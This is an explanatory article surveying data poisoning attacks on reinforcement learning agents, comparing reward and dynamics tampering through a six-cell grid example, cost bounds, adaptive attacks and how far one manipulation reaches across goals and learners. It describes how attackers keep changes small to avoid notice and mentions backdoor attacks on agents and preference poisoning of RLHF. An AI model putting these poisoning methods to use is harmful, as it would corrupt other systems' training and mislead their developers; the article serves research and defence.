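# Data poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning agents across families of related tasks

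## Reinforcement learning, families of tasks and attacks during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and large language models. Because the agent learns from experience, anyone who can tamper with that experience can influence what it learns. Security researchers call such tampering a training-time attack, or poisoning, and call the agent under attack the victim.

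Most of the research concerns one victim agent with one task. But developers may train many agents in copies of one simulator, or one agent for many goals. The harm from a single act of tampering then depends on how many of those tasks it affects, which depends on what the tasks have in common.

### A six-cell world

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma, \mu)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The start distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of beginning in each state.

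In this example, the agent moves on a grid with cells 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 below them. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each move earns a reward of −0.1, except the move into the goal, cell 3, which earns 1 and ends the episode. These rewards come from a five-cell chain in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

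A policy $\pi$ prescribes an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give as

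$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

In the grid, we can calculate the values backwards from the goal. Under the best policy, cells 2 and 6 are worth 1, because one move reaches the goal. Cells 1 and 5 are worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$, and cell 4 is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.62$. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest action value in each cell. In cell 2, moving right is worth 1 and moving down is worth 0.62, so an attacker who wants the agent to move down must overcome a gap of 0.38.

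The start distribution affects which policies count as optimal. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return over start states drawn from this distribution, so a policy can be optimal and still behave badly in cells that the agent never reaches. Two agents with the same goal but different starting cells may therefore learn different things about the same grid.

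### Tasks that share an environment

A reward function defines a task, in the usage of *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must handle new rewards without further training, and they define a family of MDPs that differ only in the reward. If the start distribution may vary as well, the result is the task family

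$$M(g, \mu) = (S, A, P, R_g, \gamma, \mu),$$

where $g$ is the goal and $R_g$ the reward function that goes with it. $P$ has no subscript, because every task runs on the same dynamics. "Reach cell 3 from cell 1" and "reach cell 1 from cell 3" are two members of one family.

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines a wider family of tasks, in which each task has an identifier and the dynamics, the rewards or both may vary with it, as when robots differ in mass. If an attacker tampers with the dynamics of one such task, the change may not appear in the next. When the tasks share the dynamics $P$, it matters a great deal whether the attacker targets the rewards or the dynamics.

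Suppose an attacker wants agents to stop moving directly from cell 2 to cell 3. The attacker can lower the reward for that move from 1 to 0.5. The detour through cells 5 and 6 is worth 0.62, so a victim that learns the poisoned values correctly will move down from cell 2 instead. Alternatively, the attacker can put a wall between cells 2 and 3. The victim then takes the same detour, and the values are the same in both cases, 0.62 in cell 2 and 0.458 in cell 1.

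A second agent must reach cell 1 from cell 3. Its rewards come from $R_1$, which the attacker has not changed, so the reward attack does not affect it. The wall, however, lengthens its shortest route from two moves to four and lowers the value of the starting cell from 0.8 to 0.458.

The successor representation shows why this holds in general. For a policy $\pi$, $M^\pi(s, s^+)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s^+$ after a start in $s$. When the reward depends on the state, Di Ventura and colleagues recover the value function as

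$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s, s^+)\, r(s^+),$$

with the dynamics in the first factor and the task in the second. Consider the policy that moves right in cells 1 and 2. From cell 1 it makes one discounted visit to cell 1 and 0.9 to cell 2. Weighting these by the rewards for the moves made there, −0.1 and 1, gives 0.8 again. Once the wall is up, the same policy bumps into it forever and the visits to cell 2 rise from 0.9 to 9. That happens under every reward function. Lowering a reward changes one $r$ and leaves every $M^\pi$ as it was.

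So changing the dynamics of a shared environment affects every task in it, while changing the rewards requires altering each task's own reward signal. If all the tasks share a reward component, such as the penalty for a move, altering that component affects them all at once. But affecting a task doesn't guarantee control over it. For example, an agent that must get from cell 1 to cell 4 also trains in the walled grid, but its one-move route is still the best.

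In *Poisoning the Well*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that exploits this asymmetry. Each victim learns from its own reward signal, but a single change by the attacker alters the dynamics for the entire population. Ordinary training methods can have the same split. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), which does not study attacks, an agent first trains on stored transitions without rewards and later receives a small set of reward labels for each task. A corrupted transition would therefore be part of the training data behind every later task, while a corrupted label would be used for only one.

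### What an attacker can change

Rewards and dynamics are two of several things an attacker can corrupt. The tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) locates the others in the basic training loop. When the environment draws a start state, the attacker may alter the agent's observation of it. When the agent picks an action, the attacker may replace it before it takes effect. The environment then produces a reward and a next state, and the attacker may change either before it reaches the agent. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a stored dataset, the attacker can edit the records before training begins. Overviews of the field in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still classify poisoning attacks in much the same way.

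These categories overlap, so terminology varies too. According to *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), randomly perturbing the victim's observations during training is enough to give it a false picture of the dynamics, even though the real dynamics never change. Swapping the victim's actions has a similar effect, because its learning rule credits each outcome to the action it chose rather than the one that was executed. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker controls a second agent whose behaviour the victim has to deal with, and does not directly change the environment or the feedback. Wu and colleagues classify tampering with the dynamics as an attack on the state space. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, use "environment poisoning" for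 changes to either rewards or dynamics. The narrower usage, in which environment poisoning means changing the dynamics and reward poisoning means changing the rewards, separates two kinds of attack that behave very differently across tasks.

Poisoning attacks happen while the agent is learning and change its policy, so their effects last after the attacker has gone. Test-time attacks happen after training and leave the policy unchanged. The attacker feeds the agent misleading inputs, and the bad decisions stop when those inputs stop. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a behaviour during training that appears at test time only when a chosen signal is present.

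Poisoning is also an old problem in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and an attacker can rewrite the labels. The tutorial points out that the same method works on an agent that imitates recorded actions. Most reinforcement learning agents don't imitate, so the attacker has to make the unwanted action earn the most reward. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) adds that an agent learning online generates its own data, so the attacker cannot inspect the full training set and plan in advance.

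Attackers also have a reason to change little, since large changes are easier to notice. Rakhsha and colleagues measure attack cost as the size of the difference between the original and the poisoned environment. For rewards this is

$$\|\widehat{R} - \overline{R}\|_p = \Big(\sum_{s,a} |\widehat{R}(s,a) - \overline{R}(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $\overline{R}$ the original reward function and $\widehat{R}$ the poisoned one. The reward attack in the grid costs 0.5 for any $p$, because it alters one entry. For dynamics they first add up the changes in probability over next states, for each state and action. The wall turns a certain arrival in cell 3 into a certain stay in cell 2, a change of 2, which is the largest possible, and it does the same in the other direction. The two costs are in different units, so the comparison does not make the wall four times as expensive.

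### What the attacker wants and knows

Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, classify attacks by intent, what is altered, the attacker's access to the victim and when the attack takes place. They divide attacks by intent into destructive attacks, which make the victim bad at its own task, and constructive attacks, which make it learn a behaviour that the attacker chose and that it would not otherwise have learned. The tutorial treats destructive attacks as a special case of constructive ones, in which the targets are all policies whose value $V^\pi(\mu)$ falls below some threshold $c$ and the attacker does not care which of them the victim learns.

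I would not merge the two where several goals are in play.

The threshold depends on one task's rewards and start distribution, so the same change can ruin one agent and leave another unharmed. By contrast, a chosen behaviour such as "never cross from cell 2 to cell 3" means the same thing for every agent in the grid.

White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows, but papers define the terms differently. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues knows the original rewards and dynamics but not the victim's algorithm or internal parameters. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies that attack as white-box and reserves "black-box" for an attacker who starts out knowing neither the environment nor the algorithm. Bector and colleagues (2024) also classify it as white-box, although their criterion is access to the victim's internals, which this attacker lacks. In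 the "ultra-blackbox" setting of *Poisoning the Well*, the attacker learns about the victims only by watching their behavior, but it does receive the environment's current dynamics as an input.

A label alone is therefore little guide to whether the attacker knows the environment, the learning algorithm, and the victim's current state of learning, and each has to be checked separately. The last is the hardest to obtain and can greatly reduce the time an attack takes. According to the tutorial, an attack that adapts to the victim's table of action values can succeed in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states, while one that ignores the table may need exponentially many.

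### Four kinds of reach

The reach of an attack is the range of cases over which it still works. Four things can vary from case to case.

| Reach over | What differs between victims | Example in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | The start distribution $\mu$ | Heading for cell 3 from cell 1, or from cell 6 |
| Goals | The reward function $R_g$ | Heading for cell 3, or for cell 1 |
| Learners | The algorithm, its settings or its random seed | Two different algorithms, both heading for cell 3 |
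| Environments | The dynamics $P$, sometimes also $S$ and $A$ | The six-cell grid, or one with another layout |

Success on one row does not imply success on the others. The wall diverts an agent that starts in cell 1 and heads for cell 3, but makes no difference to one that starts in cell 6. Under some assumptions, an attack that works from one start state works from all of them. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, so the long-run average reward, which their victims maximise, does not depend on where the agent began. This does not carry over to agents that act in short episodes.

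The word "universal" in a paper's title most often misleads readers about an attack's reach across environments. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) presents a "universal" backdoor attack, tested in six environments, that computes the poisoned rewards afresh from each victim's own completed episodes. This is necessary because, as the paper also proves, fixed reward changes that are the same in every state and every MDP fail in some environments, however large the changes are. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports success on 11 tasks and three learning algorithms with a framework that monitors each victim and retunes the rewards during training. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) describes its attack as applicable to general environments, but the attacker likewise runs it again for each victim.

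These results are of the form "for every victim there is a manipulation that works". They do not imply the stronger claim that a single manipulation works for every victim.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do aim at the stronger kind. They look for a single set of changes to the rewards in a stored dataset that makes every algorithm in a class $\mathcal{L}$ learn a policy that performs poorly. They restrict the class to algorithms that find nearly the best policy the data supports, because an algorithm that ignored rewards would be immune. "Universal" here means that the attack works across learners in this class, with the aim of degrading performance on one task. The claim does not cover a second goal with its own reward labels.

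The attack in *Poisoning the Well* has some of both. Each change to the dynamics applies to every member of the population at once, but the strategy chooses changes based on how that population behaves. When Bector and colleagues reuse the strategy on a population of a different size, it may choose different changes.

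## Forcing one policy on one learner, from 2019

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied poisoning in reinforcement learning. Earlier work had poisoned supervised learners and bandits, which choose repeatedly among a few actions but have no sequence of states to plan for. In the 2019 paper, the attacker wants the victim to learn exactly a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which assigns one action to every state. Two papers followed in 2020, one on attacks that change the dynamics and one on attacks that respond to the victim's progress. All three papers study a single victim with a single task, but their conditions for success determine which other start states, and to some extent which other learners and goals, the same manipulation would cover.

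### Rewriting the rewards in a stored dataset

In the attack studied by Ma and colleagues, the victim learns from $T$ stored records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It first fits a model of the environment, estimating the dynamics $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ as the fraction of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, and the reward $\hat R(s,a)$ as the average reward recorded for that state and action. It then computes the best policy for that model. The attacker has the whole dataset, knows how the victim fits its model, and can change any reward but no state or action.

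The cheapest attack solves

$$\min_{\mathbf r,\hat R,Q}\ \|\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha$$

subject to

$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\big],$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s).$$

Here $\mathbf r^0$ holds the original rewards, $\mathbf r$ the poisoned ones, and $T_{s,a}$ is the set of records in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The victim's estimate $\hat R(s,a)$ is the average of the poisoned rewards in $T_{s,a}$. The first constraint is the Bellman equation, and the second makes the target action at least $\varepsilon$ better than every other action in every state. Without $\varepsilon$ there would be no smallest successful change to the rewards, because the attacker could always make the change slightly smaller.

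The Bellman equation for an optimal policy normally contains a maximum over the next action, which would make the problem hard. But the second constraint guarantees that the target action has the highest value, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's value. All the constraints are then linear and the problem is convex, so standard software finds the global minimum.

A solution always exists. The attacker can give every target action the value $\varepsilon$ and every other action the value 0. By the Bellman equation, the rewards that produce these values are $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for all others. These rewards don't depend on the dynamics or the original rewards, so an attacker who overwrites every reward this way could force $\pi^\dagger$ on an agent with any goal, in any environment with the same states and actions. The attack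 would be conspicuous because it deletes the original task.

The cheapest attack changes far less. Its cost depends on how bad the target policy looked on clean data, which Ma and colleagues measure by

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max_{s,\;a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}\Big[\varepsilon-\big(Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-Q^0(s,a)\big)\Big]_+,$$

where $Q^0$ holds the clean action values and $[x]_+$ is $x$ or 0, whichever is larger. They prove that

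$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,\big(\min_{s,a}|T_{s,a}|\big)^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \|\mathbf r^*-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the six-cell grid, the gap is 0.38 if the attacker wants the agent to move down from cell 2. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the other cells left at their best actions, $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is 0.48. The largest single reward change in the attack that changes the rewards least is therefore between 0.024 and 0.456.

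One of their experiments uses a larger grid. Entering a grey cell earns −10, a white cell −1 and the goal 2, after which the agent stays at the goal and earns nothing more. On clean data, the victim learns to take a long route. The attacker wants it to take a shorter route that incurs two −10 penalties. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one record for each state and action, the attack succeeded by changing the rewards by 2.64 in the $\ell_2$ norm, while the original rewards have a norm of 21.61.

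When Ma and colleagues instead measured the size of an attack by the sum of absolute changes to the rewards, the smallest attack altered only one, adding 3.27 to the reward for the action "go up" in the goal cell. The agent could then stay at the goal and collect that reward forever, so reaching the goal sooner was worth incurring two penalties. Inspecting the rewards along the forced route would not have revealed the attack, because they were unchanged.

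They also attacked a controller for a simulated vehicle, using a separate version of the optimisation problem. Changing 10 of 400 rewards was enough to send the vehicle to a different destination. The attacker cannot force just any policy in this setting, because the controller only produces linear policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

Ma and colleagues did not test a second goal, but one of their lemmas gives a guarantee for very similar goals. If no reward changes by more than $\eta$, no optimal action value changes by more than $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. So if a second task's rewards differ from the first's by at most $\eta$, and the attacker adds the same changes to them, the target actions stay best as long as $\eta<(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is 0.005 per step, whereas moving the goal in the six-cell grid changes some rewards by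 1.1. The attack may still work beyond the limit, but the lemma no longer guarantees it. An attack designed to keep its changes small alters the rewards no more than one task requires, which leaves little margin for other tasks.

### A margin over every alternative policy

Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change either the rewards or the dynamics of the environment itself. The attack succeeds if the target policy beats every alternative on long-run average reward, $\rho$, in the poisoned environment $\widehat M$ by a margin $\epsilon$:

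$$\rho(\pi_\dagger,\widehat M)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi,\widehat M)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every } \pi\neq\pi_\dagger.$$

This margin applies to the scores of whole policies, while the one in Ma and colleagues applies to single actions.

Checking the condition directly is impractical because there are $|A|^{|S|}-1$ alternative policies, or about $10^{30}$ for a chain of 100 states with two actions. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in exactly one state, which leaves 100 policies to check for this chain.

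The proof restores the target action one state at a time. Suppose $\pi_\dagger$ scores higher than each of these one-state deviations. Then the target action has the highest action value in every state, and $\pi_\dagger$ is the only optimal policy. A policy that deviates in five states is therefore not optimal, and restoring the target action in at least one of those states must improve it. The same step applies to the remaining four deviations, and repeats until one is left. Each step raises the score, so the five-state deviation scores below some one-state deviation, which already scores below $\pi_\dagger$ by $\epsilon$.

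With the comparisons reduced to a manageable number, the difficulty depends on what the attacker changes. The score of a policy is

$$\rho^\pi=\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$. If only the rewards change, these shares stay the same and the attacker can calculate them in advance. Every comparison is then linear in the rewards, and the problem is convex. If the dynamics change, the shares change with them. They must satisfy $\mu^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s',\pi(s'),s)\,\mu^\pi(s')$, which multiplies one unknown by another, so the problem is in general no longer convex.

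It may also have no solution, for example when every action in every state earns the same reward, because then no change to the dynamics can make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues also require each transition to keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of its original probability, so that every state remains reachable. This rules out a complete wall like the one in the six-cell grid, but their experiments use $\delta=0.0001$, with which an attacker could come very close to one.

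Their cost bounds use a quantity for each state and non-target action,

$$\overline\chi_\epsilon(s,a)=\left[\frac{\overline\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\overline\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger}+\epsilon}{\overline\mu^{\,\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right]^+,$$

where $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ follows the target except that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the bars refer to the original environment. If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, $\overline\chi_\epsilon(s,a)$ is exactly the amount to subtract from the reward for $a$ in $s$. The division by $\overline\mu$ means that a rarely visited state needs a larger change, because its reward counts for little in the average. For reward attacks in general,

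$$\frac{\overline\alpha}{2}\,\|\overline\chi_\epsilon\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\widehat R-\overline R\|_p\ \le\ \|\overline\chi_\epsilon\|_p.$$

The coefficient $\overline\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. In the test environments, a 10% chance of a random jump makes $\overline\alpha$ 0.1. When cost is measured by the largest single change, the upper bound is then 20 times the lower bound. In a fully predictable grid, $\overline\alpha$ is 0 and the lower bound is useless.

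The bounds for dynamics attacks are weaker. The lower bound also contains the factor $\delta$, so it is close to zero when $\delta$ is 0.0001. The upper bound comes from an attack that redirects non-target actions towards the target policy's worst state, so it holds only if the policy's expected future return is sufficiently higher than its return from that state. Which state is worst depends on the rewards of one task. For an agent whose goal is that state, the same redirection would make the non-target actions more attractive. A change to shared dynamics affects every goal, as the wall did, but this attack secures the target policy for only one of them.

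### The navigation task and the choice of learner

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the same work, also covers victims that discount future rewards and attackers who change rewards and dynamics together. The experiments use a short chain and a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each. Three states carry a reward of −2.5, two a reward of 1 and three a reward of 0, and the experimenters vary the ninth state's reward between −5 and 5. An action moves the agent as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends it to a random state.

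When the victim planned in the poisoned environment, attacks that could change rewards always succeeded, and their cost rose with the margin. Attacks that changed only the dynamics became impossible once the margin was large enough. The four-state chain showed the same pattern, with dynamics-only attacks impossible above a margin of 0.75. Changing rewards and dynamics together could cost much less than changing either alone.

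Convex attack problems were faster to solve on chains of 100 states. The reward attack took 0.61 seconds, the dynamics attack 127 seconds and the joint attack 273 seconds. When the attacker could not change the rewards or transitions of the target actions, the joint attack took 1.27 seconds, because the problem then splits into a small convex problem for each non-target action in each state.

That restriction matters even more when the victim learns by acting. A victim that has adopted the target policy takes target actions at almost every step. An attacker who altered the feedback for those actions would have to keep doing so, and the total alteration would grow in proportion to time. An attacker who alters only the feedback for other actions has to intervene only when the victim takes a non-target action.

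Rakhsha and colleagues tested both versions of the attack in the navigation task, without using any knowledge of the learning algorithm. They tried them on UCRL, which explores less as it becomes more certain, and on Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and here explored at a constant rate. Under the restricted attack, both learners mostly followed the target policy with little tampering. The share of actions that departed from that policy kept falling with UCRL but levelled off with Q-learning, because the Q-learning agent never stopped trying actions at random.

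The theory behind these experiments covers far more than two algorithms. The regret of a learner is the reward it loses by not acting optimally from the beginning. For victims that maximise average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the expected share of steps on which the victim departs from the target is at most

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\text{Regret}(T,\widehat M)\big]+2\,\|V^{\pi_\dagger}\|_\infty\Big),$$

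where $T$ is now the number of steps and $\mu_{\max}$ is at most 1. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the bound shrinks to zero. Many algorithms come with such a guarantee, and one poisoned environment works on all of them. This is reach over learners in the strong sense, with a single manipulation for a whole class. It also means that a better learner adopts the attacker's policy sooner.

### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

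These attacks fix the poisoned rewards in advance. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* compares such attacks with adaptive ones, which respond to the victim's current action values. The victim uses Q-learning, and the attacker may change any reward by at most $\Delta$.

If $\Delta$ is too small, no attack can succeed. A bonus of $\Delta$ at every step adds at most $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ to an action value, and a penalty subtracts at most as much. Raising the target action and lowering its rival can therefore close a gap of $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and no more. Let $g$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the target action. The attacker cannot make the victim keep the target policy if

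$$\Delta<\Delta_2=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

A lower threshold, $\Delta_1$, depends on the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Below it, the victim eventually learns its original optimal policy despite the attack. Later work, from 2022, covers in more detail what poisoning cannot achieve.

A fixed attack is certain to succeed above

$$\Delta_3=\frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

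For the move down from cell 2 in the six-cell grid, $g$ is 0.38, so an attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.019 must fail, and one who can change each by more than 0.361 can succeed. At $\gamma=0.9$ the upper threshold is always 19 times the lower. On the paper's five-state chain the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132, but all the attacks tested at a limit of 0.1 worked, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

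The same chain shows why fixed attacks can be slow. The agent starts next to the goal at the right end, and the attacker wants it to move right everywhere except in the left-most state, where it should keep walking into the wall. As the agent learns to move right, it reaches the left-most state less often, because only a long run of random moves will take it there. The expected wait for such a run grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

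An adaptive attacker first rewards the victim for moving left, teaches it the target action at the far end, and then works back towards the start. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states if the attacker cares about only a few of them and $\Delta$ is large enough, about 1 on this chain.

In simulations of 100,000 steps, the victim was off target for an average of 9,430 steps under a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2, and 30.4 steps under an adaptive attack with a limit of 1. This comparison is unfair because the limits differ. In a fairer one, both kinds of attack had a limit of 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states. The time off target grew roughly exponentially with the number of states under the best fixed attack and only linearly under the adaptive ones. But at a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

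Adaptive attacks are faster than fixed ones but harder to reuse. They depend on the victim's current action values, so a second victim with a different history needs its own sequence of reward changes. A fixed attack, by contrast, is a table of these changes that anyone can apply to another victim with the same task.

### Starting from another state

A fixed attack, by contrast, can carry over to agents that start elsewhere. Rakhsha and colleagues use an identity that links the score of a policy to its action values:

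$$\rho^{\pi_\dagger}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}=\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)\,\big(V^{\pi_\dagger}(s)-Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)\big).$$

If the attack has succeeded, the left side is at least $\epsilon$. The share $\mu$ is at most 1, so the bracket on the right must also be at least $\epsilon$ in every state and for every non-target action. This difference in value depends only on what happens from $s$ onwards, not on where the agent began. The target action is therefore strictly best in every state of the poisoned task, and a victim that has converged to the optimal values will follow $\pi_\dagger$ from any starting state.

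The margin in score doesn't carry over in the same way, because a new start distribution changes $\mu$. If the agent rarely visits a state, a wrong action there barely lowers its score. Ma and colleagues avoid this issue because their constraint applies to the action values in each state and doesn't involve a start distribution.

All this assumes that the attacker forces the target action in every state. An attacker who cares about one agent with one starting point may need to force it only in the states on that agent's route. In the six-cell grid, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 and the attacker wants it to reach cell 3 by the lower row, through cells 4, 5 and 6. Lowering the reward for moving right from cell 1 by 0.45 and the reward for moving up from cell 5 by 0.1 makes each move on that route the best by at least 0.1, so the agent follows it. An agent that starts in cell 2 still moves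 straight to cell 3, because the rewards on its route have not changed.

To make the attack work on that agent too, the attacker can lower the reward for moving from cell 2 to cell 3 by 0.5 and the reward for moving right from cell 1 by 0.1. The agent then goes down from cell 2, and the attacker's chosen action is best by at least 0.1 in every cell. This version changes the rewards by a total of 0.6, compared with 0.55 for the first. The difference is small because the first version left only one cell out of the target. In general, adding states to the target can never reduce the smallest total change the attacker needs.

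The attack on the larger grid in Ma and colleagues has the same loophole, even though their constraint covers every state. They chose new actions only for the cells on the forced route and kept the clean optimal action everywhere else. An agent that starts outside the route behaves as it would have without the attack until it steps onto the route, which may never happen.

Convergence is a strong assumption for a victim that learns by acting. A planner with a stored dataset computes an action for every state, provided that the data contain every action in every state at least once, as Ma and colleagues require. An online learner learns only from the states it visits, and *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* points out that the attack never succeeds in a target state the victim never visits. On the chain, a victim that starts next to the goal may train for a very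 long time without learning the target action at the far end, while one that starts at the far end meets the poisoned rewards there on its first step. The two can behave differently for as long as anyone is likely to train them, even with the same manipulation and the same algorithm.

In both versions of their work, Rakhsha and colleagues leave two extensions to future research. One is a target that specifies only part of a policy, which the definitions in the paper on adaptive attacks already allowed. The other is an attack on agents that use transfer learning, where learning from one task helps with another.

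## How an attacker's objective becomes a rule that covers many goals

A full target policy specifies the victim's action in every state, regardless of the victim's own goal. If an attacker forces one such policy on many agents that share an environment but have different goals, most will stop doing what their developers trained them to do, and the developers will probably notice. An attacker who only wants the agents to stay out of one room can restrict only the actions that lead into it.

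The table lists the main ways to write such an aim. Here $\pi$ is the victim's final policy, and $\mu^\pi(s)$ is again the (discounted) share of time that policy spends in state $s$.

| Aim | What it demands of the victim | What the victim may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Full target policy | $\pi(s)=\pi^\dagger(s)$ in every state | Nothing |
| Set of acceptable policies | Every near-optimal policy belongs to the set | Any policy in the set |
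| Forbidden states | $\mu^\pi(s)=0$ for each of them | Everything it does elsewhere |
| Required states | It reaches one of them | When it goes, by what route, and what it does afterwards |
| The attacker's own reward $g$ | As large a total of $g$ as the attacker can bring about | Whatever does not affect $g$ |

Some later attacks tie a behaviour to a trigger or describe it with a learned encoding.

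### Permitted actions

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a well-meaning designer who changes an agent's rewards to keep it away from unsafe actions. The paper calls this the dual of a reward poisoning attack. The mathematics doesn't depend on the designer's motives, so an attacker could use it too.

For each state $s$, the designer lists the permitted actions $A_s^{\text{adm}}$. A policy is admissible if it takes a permitted action in every state it visits. The agent may adopt any deterministic policy that scores within $\epsilon$ of the best one, and the designer solves

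$$\min_{R}\ \max_{\pi}\ \|\overline R-R\|_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\overline R}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{OPT}^{\epsilon}(R)\subseteq\Pi^{\text{adm}},\ \ \pi\in\text{OPT}^{\epsilon}(R).$$

$\text{OPT}^\epsilon(R)$ is the set of policies the agent might adopt under the new rewards $R$, and $\rho^{\pi,\overline R}$ is the score of its policy $\pi$ under the original rewards $\overline R$. The weight $\lambda$ is how much the designer cares about the agent's original task. An attacker who doesn't care about that task sets $\lambda$ to zero, but one who wants to avoid attention has a reason to keep it positive.

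This constraint is weaker than a full target policy, but the problem is harder to solve. Ma and colleagues showed that forcing one given policy by changing rewards is a convex problem. With a set, the problem also includes choosing which admissible policy to make optimal, and there may be exponentially many. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the optimum to within a factor that grows with the number of states and actions is NP-hard. They therefore solve a substitute problem, which picks one admissible policy and forces it in the states that policy visits. The resulting objective value is worse than the true optimum by at most $\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive share of time that any policy spends in any state.

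If actions don't affect which state comes next, each state becomes a separate problem and the substitute has an exact solution. Suppose a permitted action has a reward of 0.2, two forbidden ones have rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the permitted action's reward must be at least 0.1 higher than both. The smallest change in the $\ell_2$ norm raises the permitted action's reward to 0.65 and lowers the higher forbidden reward to 0.55, leaving the other forbidden reward alone because it is already low enough. This change has a norm of 0.64, whereas lowering only the forbidden rewards would require a change of norm 0.98.

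Banihashem and colleagues tested their method on three small navigation tasks. In one of them, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, every other action gives −1, and the shortest route runs along a cliff edge that is off limits. Their search starts from the best admissible policy for the original task and looks for alternatives that are easier to enforce. In this task, the search kept its starting policy, and the agent took a longer route to the goal. A simpler method, which picks the admissible policy with the smallest gaps in action value, made the agent alternate between the starting cell and the one below it, so it obeyed the rule but never reached the goal.

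In another task, the forbidden goal pays 50 and the permitted goals pay 10 and 5. The search steered the agent to the goal that pays 5 because this was easier to enforce. The rule allows either permitted goal, but the method forces a single policy, chosen partly for how easy it is to enforce. With many victims, this defeats the purpose of a rule, because a compliant policy that suits one goal may be useless for another.

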